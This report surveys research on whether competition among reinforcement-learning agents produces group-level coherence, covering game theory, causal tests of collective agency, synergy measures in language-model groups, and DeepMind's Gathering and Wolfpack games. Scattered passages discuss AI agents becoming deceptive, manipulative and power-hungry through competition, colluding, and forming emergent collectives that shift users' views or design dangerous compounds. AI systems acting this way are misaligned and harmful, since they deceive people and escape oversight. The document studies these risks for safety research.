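# Whether competition in multi-agent reinforcement learning produces group-level coherence

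## What it means for competing agents to act as a group

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents in one environment, where each agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase the reward it receives. The agents' interests often conflict, for example when they forage for the same food or when one can win only if another loses. Researchers disagree about whether such competition leaves a set of individuals that get in each other's way or can produce something that acts as a unit and even has a goal of its own.

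In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that competition between AI systems would make them less coherent as a group. He was considering the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any task a human can, arrives as many systems working together. He thought that if those systems learn mainly to cooperate during training, they are more likely to form a goal-directed collective, even if no single member is very goal-directed. But he expected training to involve some competition between members as well, which might also teach them to seek influence to outcompete each other.

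A group can be less coherent without being safer. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo expects a collective AGI to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of the same intelligence, since its members' goals may push in different directions. But competition between members could still push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo compares this to competition between companies, which makes humans more dangerous from a chimpanzee's point of view even if no company intends it.

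By contrast, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that rivalry between groups tends to align the incentives of the members within each group. For example, insect colonies with less internal conflict outcompete other colonies. They also list this idea among their open questions, so it is best read as a hypothesis. This report discusses the theory behind it later, alongside the experiments on rival groups.

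### Agents, rewards and games

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. For an agent on its own, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. When several agents interact, an agent usually has no single best policy, because the reward it gets from a policy depends on what the others do.

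The simplest way to train several agents is to have each one learn independently, updating on its own reward and treating the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, points out that this is correct as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed, but fails once they are learning too. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each learner always plays whatever currently looks best, the pair cycles through the four possible outcomes for as long as training runs.

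In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Leibo and colleagues explain that this is useful because the opponent is never much too strong or much too weak, so the agent always has something to learn. Programs trained through self-play have reached expert level at backgammon, chess and Go. However, an agent can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, if it loses the ability to beat its earlier versions, so designers usually keep past policies as opponents.

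For most of what follows, the reward structure matters more than the training method. Agents all receive the same reward in a fully cooperative game, while in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. Most situations are mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Even a fully cooperative game can go badly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a common reward makes it hard to work out which agents earned it (the credit assignment problem), and that coordinating their actions can also be difficult.

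### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row agent's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better even when the agent doesn't know what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability $q$, defecting brings $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ on average and cooperating brings $3q$, which is less by $1 + q$. The same holds for the other agent, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

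Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, a joint policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's policies. Independent learners don't need to do this reasoning. With its partner's choice held fixed, a learner faces two options that pay either 3 and 5 or 0 and 1, and trial and error favours defection in both cases.

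Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. In a sequential social dilemma, agents play over many steps, so cooperating or defecting is a policy, such as leaving enough fish in a pond, rather than a single move. The argument for defecting in a one-shot game does not automatically hold over many steps, because agents can respond to what others did earlier.

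A designer who controls the rewards can remove the dilemma by giving each agent the sum of both payoffs. Each agent then gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if only one defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, since it yields 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. This is called reward sharing, and it makes the game fully cooperative without changing the agents' available moves. So when an experiment produces a cooperative team, it matters a great deal whether the agents learned to cooperate despite a reason to defect or the reward scheme had already removed that reason.

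### Competition within a group and between groups

Competition can be within-group, among the members of the group whose coherence is in question, or between-group, with one group against another. In the two-team zero-sum games that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, such as simulated football, the members of each team share one reward, which is the negative of the opposing team's. All the competition is therefore between teams. However well a team plays, its performance is weak evidence against Ngo's claim, which concerned members who compete with each other.

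Leibo and colleagues make the same distinction in terms borrowed from biology. They separate challenges that come from rivals outside a unit from those that come from miscoordination or competition among its own parts, and they say that a collective generally works best once it has suppressed most of its internal competition. Cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense, is one of their examples of that suppression failing. They and Ngo therefore agree about within-group competition. It is still unclear whether pressure from a rival group is enough to make members cooperate when each collects its own reward. A football team with a shared reward can't settle this, because an experiment would need rival groups whose members can also gain by acting against their own group.

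The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the group. Two shops that undercut each other are competitors, but to their customers they are also a group, and the customers have good reason to care whether the shops act as one.

### Three senses of coherence

Group-level coherence is the degree to which a group acts as a unit. The term can have at least three meanings, and even in very small games a group can be coherent in one sense but not another.

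One sense of acting as a group is achieving a high joint return, the sum of all members' rewards. This can be compared with what a central planner could achieve by controlling every member. Garrido-Merchán uses a standard traffic example as the smallest case where independent learners provably do worse than a planner. One road always takes an hour. The other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers who use it, so half an hour if half use it and an hour if all do. Since the second road is never slower, every driver takes it, and every trip lasts an hour. A planner would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes. A better learning algorithm would not close the gap, because the drivers are already doing what their incentives reward, but a toll on the second road would change those incentives and close it.

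Coordinated behaviour is different from a high joint return. A group is coordinated when what each member does makes sense given what the others are doing. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. A pair with a settled habit about who gives way never crashes, and neither driver gains by breaking the habit alone. The pair is well coordinated, but its joint return is 9, when swerving together would have brought 12. A group can also have a high joint return without coordination, as when foragers in an orchard with more fruit than they can eat pay each other no attention.

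In the most demanding sense, a group acts as one when a single goal predicts what it does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent when one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The members needn't share that goal or even know about it. A market of buyers and sellers, one of the paper's examples, may look unified even though its members have different objectives.

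A single goal can predict a group's behaviour without being good for its members. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each outcome can be given a score: 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if exactly one defects, and 3 if both defect. Whenever one agent switches its move, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the score does. Switching to defection gains an agent 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Game theorists call such a score a potential function. Agents that improve their own payoffs one at a time will therefore raise the score until it reaches its maximum at mutual defection. Describing the pair as a single agent that maximises the score would correctly predict its behaviour, even though mutual defection gives the lowest joint return.

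It seems doubtful that the pair is a collective agent, since two separate selfish goals predict the same behaviour just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues raise a related worry about agency in general: any behaviour is consistent with a goal that is indifferent between all outcomes, but such a goal predicts nothing. A group goal is informative only if we can use it to predict how the group will respond when circumstances change. The next section covers formal tests of collective agency, which are meant to make this requirement precise.

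### Why group-level coherence matters for safety

Group behavior is of interest partly because very capable AI may itself be a group of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may initially emerge as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills, so that general intelligence belongs mainly to the collective. Checking each agent separately could then miss the generally intelligent system.

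More coherence is not always better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by what people want from the system. Agents may fail to cooperate when they have the same goal (miscoordination) or different goals (conflict), and both failures involve too little coherence. When people want the agents to compete, as in a market, the failure is collusion, which involves too much coherence.

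The report's section on emergent agency deals with groups that have capabilities or goals their members lack. Building a mound is an emergent capability of a termite colony, since a single termite may be unable to do it. Hammond and colleagues ascribe goals only where doing so is predictive, which is the third sense of coherence above. Modelling the colony as having the goal of building a mound predicts its behaviour very well, though it may be unreasonable to model a single termite that way. For AI, they imagine moderation bots on a large social network that each only filter unwanted content or increase engagement, but together could systematically shift users' political views. They also describe a dangerous emergent capability, in which narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous new compounds.

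These examples are hypothetical. The report calls discussion of the subject necessarily quite speculative, and this is its only section on a risk without a case study. The closest thing to a demonstration it cites is a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central control. The report, published in February 2025, reports no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those built on language models, and none that posed an obvious risk. Since then, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) has applied statistical tests for group-level structure to groups of language-model agents. It found strong evidence of such structure in groups built on Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, but little in groups built on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This structure is closer to coordinated behaviour than to a goal, and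 it doesn't show that the groups were dangerous.

Competition could also matter by changing the individual members of a group. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo suggests that humans may have become deceptive, manipulative and power-hungry because they competed with one another, and that training many agents together could do the same to AI. Ngo thought all eight claims were worth investigating but did not believe that all of them were true as stated. If this claim is right, the members of a group could be individually dangerous even when competition keeps them from uniting. Hammond and colleagues call for experiments that would help predict when undesirable behaviour emerges at the group level, and they want the degree of competition to be one of the conditions studied.

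## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a formal test of whether a single goal predicts how a group responds to changed circumstances. The test compares a detailed model, in which every member makes its own decisions, with a simpler model that replaces the members with a single rational agent. If the simpler model predicts the same outcomes, even after an intervention on the rules or the payoffs, the group counts as a collective agent.

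Interventions matter because past behaviour usually fits several explanations. Two firms that charge the same price may be acting as one, or they may face the same costs. Raising only one firm's costs and watching the other's price would help tell these apart.

### Causal games and abstractions

A causal game is a diagram whose variables are agents' decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy. Mechanisms can depend on one another, since an agent may change its policy when the payoffs or another agent's policy change. A solution of the game assigns every variable a mechanism that is consistent with the others. If every agent makes its best response to the rest, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria.

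A rationality relation lists, for each situation an agent could face, the policies that a rational agent with a given goal might adopt. A situation includes everyone else's policies. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, where the agent picks a policy that maximises its expected payoff while the other policies stay fixed. A decision-maker counts as an agent with that goal if its policy is on the list in every possible situation, not only in the one that occurs.

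An abstraction links the detailed model to the simpler one through two translations. One of them, $\tau$, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example the separate orders of a firm's buyers into the firm's total spending. The other, $\omega$, does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if intervening first and translating afterwards gives the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards. In symbols,

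$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(\tau(V);\, y) = P_{\mathcal{M}^*}(V^*;\, \omega(y))$$

for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ covers. The left side is the distribution of translated outcomes when someone makes intervention $y$ in the detailed model $\mathcal{M}$, and the right side is the distribution of outcomes in the simple model $\mathcal{M}^*$ after the translated intervention. If a game has several solutions, each side is a set of distributions, and the two sets must be identical.

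### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement-learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions with high predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the program as a whole seems to. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could draw the pair as a single reward-maximising agent, but they gave no argument.

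Suppose the world ends up in one of two states, and a reward arrives with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The actor's first option leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and its second with probability 0.6. A perfect critic predicts $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$ for the first option and $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.62$ for the second, so the actor takes the second. A single agent that maximised the reward directly would compare the same two numbers and make the same choice.

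Now suppose someone intervenes by swapping the reward probabilities of the two states. The predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and both the actor and the imagined single agent switch to the first option. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

The proof assumes a critic that predicts perfectly, but a critic partway through training often makes mistakes that the actor then follows. It also helps that the two objectives don't conflict, since the critic is trained only to make its predictions accurate, whether they are high or low.

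### Why a shared payoff is not enough

A group can fail the test even when its members all want the same thing, as a small coordination game shows. Two agents each pick A or B, and both always receive the same payoff.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Pick B** | 0 | 2 |

If both agents pick B, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both pick A, since an agent that switches to B on its own lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The pair therefore has two equilibria. A single agent controlling both choices would pick B for both, because that yields 2 instead of 1, so the simpler model has only one solution. The two models allow different outcomes, so the pair fails the test.

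The test result depends on the kind of rationality the agents have. If each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, picking B leads to 2 and picking A leads to 1, so both pick B and the pair passes.

Agents trained on a shared reward have no reason to work against a teammate, but independent learners can still get stuck at A because each one improves its own policy while treating the other's as fixed. The problem is then how the agents adapt to each other, and changing how they divide the reward would not fix it.

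### Members that do not respond

To exclude goals that rank all outcomes equally, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one that changes its policy in at least some circumstances. They then prove a result that can rule out non-trivial collective agency using only information about the members.

The main condition is that each member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The translation between the detailed model and the simple one must also meet two technical conditions. Every change in the simple model must correspond to some change in the detailed one, and the simple model must not merge different things that the group could have observed. The proof is that any change in the group's circumstances corresponds to a change in the members' circumstances, which doesn't change the members' policies. The group's policy therefore stays the same too, so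 the group is at most a trivial agent.

The result implies that a team of neural networks whose training has ended cannot be a non-trivial collective agent under interventions made after training, however well it plays. Each network still reacts to what it observes, but the rule that links its observations to its actions no longer changes. To apply the test, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs, retrain the agents, and check whether the team's new behaviour is what a single agent would have chosen.

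Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying such results to AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The method relies on the debaters being real opponents, so a proof that they cannot form a collective agent would be reassuring.

### Countries as agents

The paper's only simulation is about voting. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them each choose a level of pollution. A citizen's utility is

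$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2,$$

where $q$ is the pollution of the citizen's own country and $Q$ is the world total. The citizen benefits from domestic pollution up to a point and suffers from the total. Citizens differ in their values of $a$, $b$ and $d$, so they disagree about the right level. An intervention lowers $a$ for some of them, as a tax or a campaign might.

The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that the interventions would not change pollution. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

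| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the VCG rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. The good score was guaranteed in principle, because the sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form. Median voting is more informative, because a country following its median vote need not behave like one agent with this kind of goal. Treating it as one still removed almost nine-tenths of the error.

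Under the random dictator rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for the country. The country pursues a goal on each draw, but the goal belongs to a different citizen each time. The failure is partly due to unpredictability, since even the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules.

So a group whose members have conflicting preferences can behave as one agent if something combines those preferences consistently. In this simulation the voting rule does that, and it binds everyone, so a citizen who loses the vote can't pollute alone. Agents in a competitive environment can usually act on their own, which makes the simulation weak evidence about Ngo's worry that members would pursue influence at each other's expense.

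### What the causal test leaves open

The test can be too easy to pass because it puts almost no limits on how an intervention on the members can change the group's goal. Suppose the only intervention in the prisoner's dilemma is reward sharing, which turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation. We can predict the pair's behaviour in both cases by modelling it as a single agent that maximises the potential function in the original game and the joint return in the altered one. The pair therefore passes as a non-trivial collective agent, although modelling it as two selfish players explains the same behaviour at least as well. Jørgensen and colleagues expect any further limits to come from the context in which someone uses the test.

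*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, we can at best compare how well different descriptions predict new cases. The voting simulation makes this comparison against a baseline of no change, but not against a rival description, such as one that divides each country into a few factions.

The other large gap is that the solutions of a causal game describe where agents could settle, but not how they learn to get there. Agents that learn together may never settle, as when they cycle endlessly in matching pennies. The paper reports no reinforcement-learning experiment, but an appendix suggests that researchers could replace exact best responses with approximate ones, or treat each trained policy as a single move in a larger game and analyse that game instead.

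### Synergy

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* looks for group-level structure in records of the agents' behavior. Its key concept is synergy, the information the agents provide about something only when they are considered together.

Matching pennies is a good illustration. If both players show heads or tails at random, seeing one coin tells an observer nothing about who won. Seeing both coins settles the matter. Each coin alone carries zero bits of information about the winner and the two together carry one bit, all of it synergy. The opposite is redundancy, as when two thermometers in the same room give the same reading. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write the full breakdown for two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$ as

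$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target. The terms on the right are the redundant information, the information unique to each source, and the synergy.

The example also shows that synergy does not imply cooperation. The players in matching pennies have completely opposed interests, but the outcome still depends on both of their choices together.

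To find structure that lasts over time, Riedl takes the group's own future as the target. One of his measures compares how well the group's state $V$ predicts its next state with how well the members predict it separately:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than the sum of its parts does. Adding up the parts counts shared information more than once, so redundancy can push the score below zero even in a group with real synergy. A second measure avoids this by working with pairs of agents. It estimates how much two agents' current choices jointly reveal about their next choices, beyond what either reveals alone, and takes the median over all pairs.

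### The guessing game

Riedl applied these measures to groups of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see each other's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

A group does badly in this game if its agents all reason the same way. Suppose the target is 125 and all ten agents guess 25. The sum is 250, which is too high, so they all move to 12, and the sum of 120 is too low. Ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach 125 unless some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

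Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. The table shows the main results, where each $p$-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

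| Prompt | Groups with significant pair synergy | Whole predicts more than parts ($p$) | Three agents jointly predict the group's next error ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.97 |
| Persona | 44% | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.85 |
| Theory of mind | 18% | 0.02 | $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Synergy was present with all three prompts, but it was weakest in the groups whose members were told to think about each other. Those groups were more aligned than the others. The guesses of any three members carried a lot of information about where the group was heading, and adding a third agent to the most informative pair added almost no information. Their members also took on more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

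Success rates in the game did not differ significantly between prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both ($p = 0.014$). This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions.

The evidence for synergy is weaker than the smallest $p$-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the whole-versus-parts test at the 5% threshold, no more than expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. The comparison between prompts also depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels rather than two and corrected for time trends, pair synergy was significant with the plain and persona prompts but not with the theory-of-mind prompt. When he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that search without coordinating, only the theory-of-mind groups passed.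 Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which target to predict and over what timescale, or how to measure redundancy.

Among the other models, groups built on Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved between 51% and 75% of their games, depending on the model and prompt, while groups built on Llama 3.1 8B never solved more than 14%. Qwen3 agents often noticed that the group was oscillating but reasoned in circles about what the others would do, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess when in doubt.

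The main limitation of Riedl's study for the question of competition is that its task gives the agents no rival interests to overcome. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out that the agents know that a group exists and have instructions to help it reach the target. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which can arise in very simple systems.

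### Trained agents

Reinforcement learning researchers need such tests because they usually judge a team by its return or win rate. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared teams trained to cooperate and found that policies with similar returns could coordinate in substantially different ways. Penalising poor coordination during training also changed how agents behaved but barely affected the return.

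Nobody seems to have applied either the causal test or the synergy test to a group of agents that learned by competing. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a related measure of emergence to reinforcement-learning agents, but the parts it measures are neurons inside a single agent. The measure predicted how much reward the agent would eventually earn, which is encouraging for the method but isn't evidence about groups.

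*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) is the closest work on a group task. It compares language models with people in the same guessing game. When players learned the exact size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while the models overshot and corrected about 139%. No language-model agent ever kept one guess for a whole game, but in groups of ten or more, 19% of the human players did, which left fewer people to coordinate.

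Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward one model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. The untrained model almost always changed its guess, but by the end of training it almost never did. Groups that used versions from the middle of training often solved the most games. The researchers did not measure synergy, and the reward depended on each agent's own answer rather than the group's success. The agents learned a habit that happened to help the group, without learning from each other or having a reason to compete.

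## Gathering and Wolfpack: learning to fight or to hunt together

Competition within a group is easiest to study with two agents that share a world but have separate rewards. DeepMind researchers built two small video games for this purpose, Gathering and Wolfpack, two years before their work on rival groups. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used the games to introduce the idea of a sequential social dilemma. Gathering is still in use, for example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write policies and tests those policies on a version of the game.

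### The two games

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. It sees only the squares in front of it, up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it up, and a new one grows in its place after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is tagged, which removes it from the game for a while. Tagging brings no reward, so the only reason to tag a rival is to collect apples alone until it returns. The researchers varied how long apples take to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out.

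In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. The wolf that touches the prey gets a reward, and so does the other wolf if it is within a distance called the capture radius. Each wolf gets more from a joint capture than a lone wolf would, because two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. The researchers varied the capture radius and the group bonus, which is the ratio of the reward for a joint capture to the reward for a lone one.

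The conflict of interest is greater in Gathering, where an apple that one agent eats is lost to the other. In Wolfpack, a wolf loses nothing by having its partner nearby at the moment of capture. But getting together takes time, and if one wolf waits, its partner may catch the prey alone.

### How the agents learned

Each agent used deep Q-learning. It has a neural network that estimates $Q(o,a)$, the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ after observing $o$. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate. After receiving a reward $r$ and making a new observation $o'$, it adjusts the estimate:

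$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the better-informed one. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With the default of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

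The agents were independent learners, trained on a stored batch of recent experience (100,000 steps by default). They acted at random at first and still chose a random action 10% of the time by the end of training. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent chose its actions based only on what it could see at that moment, so it could not retaliate for an attack that had left no visible trace.

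### What the agents learned

The researchers measured aggression in Gathering by how often agents fired the beam, relative to the time both were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents were most aggressive when apples grew back slowly and tagged agents stayed out for a long time. They were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or tagging removed a rival only briefly. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

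Agents fought more when being tagged removed the victim for longer, because the attacker then had more time alone with the apples. Greater harm often deters conflict, but here it falls on the victim, and an independent learner's reward doesn't include harm to its rival.

In Wolfpack, the researchers counted how many wolves were within the capture radius at each capture. The average rose with both the group bonus and the radius. The rise with the bonus is better evidence of cooperation, because a larger radius turns some captures into joint ones even if the wolves don't change their behaviour. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. Either they met first and then chased the prey, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

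The paper presents these rates in graphs rather than numbers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. There also seems to be no published replication.

### Checking for a social dilemma

An agent in Gathering may fire its beam rarely, often or almost constantly, so the researchers had to decide which policies to call cooperative. They labelled policies cooperative if they came from training conditions that produced little aggression, and defecting if they came from conditions that produced a lot. In Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from training with a high bonus and a large radius, and the defecting policies from training with a low bonus and a small radius.

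They then paired these policies in all combinations, let each pair play an episode, and repeated this until the average rewards settled. The result is a payoff table like that of the prisoner's dilemma. It has four entries: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. The game counts as a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

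and if at least one of two further conditions holds. One is greed, $T > R$, which means that exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it. The other is fear, $P > S$, which means that defecting is the better response to a defector. The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, meets all five conditions.

Most Gathering settings that passed this check were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is present because an agent can remove a peaceful rival by tagging it and then collect all the apples. Fear is present because two aggressive agents usually take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

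Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas too, but also games of chicken, where the only motive to defect is greed, and stag hunts, where it is fear. In a stag hunt, hunting together is best for everyone, but a hunter whose partner doesn't turn up would have done better alone.

The check compares only the two pools of policies that the researchers chose, and agents could have learned others. A policy that shares apples but fires back when attacked, for example, might change the payoffs considerably.

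### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the games the same. The table shows how the tendency to defect (aggression in Gathering, lone hunting in Wolfpack) changed.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Future rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger batch of stored experience | Less | Less |
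| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Patient agents are probably more aggressive in Gathering because tagging a rival brings a reward only later, once the rival is gone. Even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them. Patient wolves hunted alone more often, which is harder to explain because the reward for waiting for a partner also comes later.

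A larger batch gives each agent more experience of the other's policy. In Gathering, this experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. In Wolfpack, it helps them learn to hunt together.

Network size had opposite effects because different things are hard to learn in the two games. A peaceful gatherer can mostly ignore its rival, but an aggressive one has to track and hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which takes coordination. The larger network made the harder policy easier to learn in both cases. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), the company's summary, reports that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the apples were.

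The results from Gathering and Wolfpack complicate Ngo's expectation that competition makes a group less coherent. Agents collected their own rewards in both games, but greater ability made the competition worse in Gathering and helped the agents work together in Wolfpack. A payoff table can't show this difference, because two games with the same payoffs may differ in which policy is harder to learn.

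### Why selfish learning can hurt the group

A short calculation with the prisoner's dilemma shows how two agents can both learn successfully and both end up worse off. Suppose they cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first player's expected payoff is

$$V_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq.$$

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied players that repeatedly make small changes to their own probability in whichever direction raises their own payoff. That direction depends on the gradient, the rate at which the payoff changes with $p$:

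$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = -(1+q).$$

This matches the earlier result that cooperating pays $1+q$ less than defecting, so the first player always learns to cooperate less. The second player does the same. The joint return, however, is $V_1 + V_2 = 2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial (V_1+V_2)}{\partial p} = 3 - 2q,$$

which is at least 1. Every step that the first player takes to help itself therefore lowers the joint return. The two gradients differ by $4-q$, the benefit that the first player's cooperation brings to the second. An independent learner leaves this out, whereas reward sharing would put it back in.

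For example, suppose both players start at 0.5 and change their probabilities by a tenth of the gradient at each step. They move to 0.35, about 0.22, about 0.09 and then 0. Each player's expected payoff falls from 2.25 to 1, even though each step a player took would have raised that player's payoff if the other player had not changed.

Singh and colleagues studied learners that each follow the gradient of their own expected payoff in infinitesimal steps. They proved that in any game with two players and two actions each, the learners' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, whatever the starting point.

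Agents may also try to beat each other, each maximising its own payoff minus its rival's. The first player's objective is then $V_1 - V_2 = 5q - 5p$, whose gradient in $p$ is $-5$. This makes the pressure to defect two and a half to five times as strong as before. The game is also zero-sum, and the players have nothing to gain by cooperating because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to each of them.

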